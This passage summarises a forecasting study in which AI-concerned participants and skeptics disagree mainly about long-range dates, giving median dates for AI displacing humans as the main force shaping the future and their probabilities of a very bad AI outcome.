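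Much of the remaining disagreement is about dates that can't be tested by forecasts due in 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.
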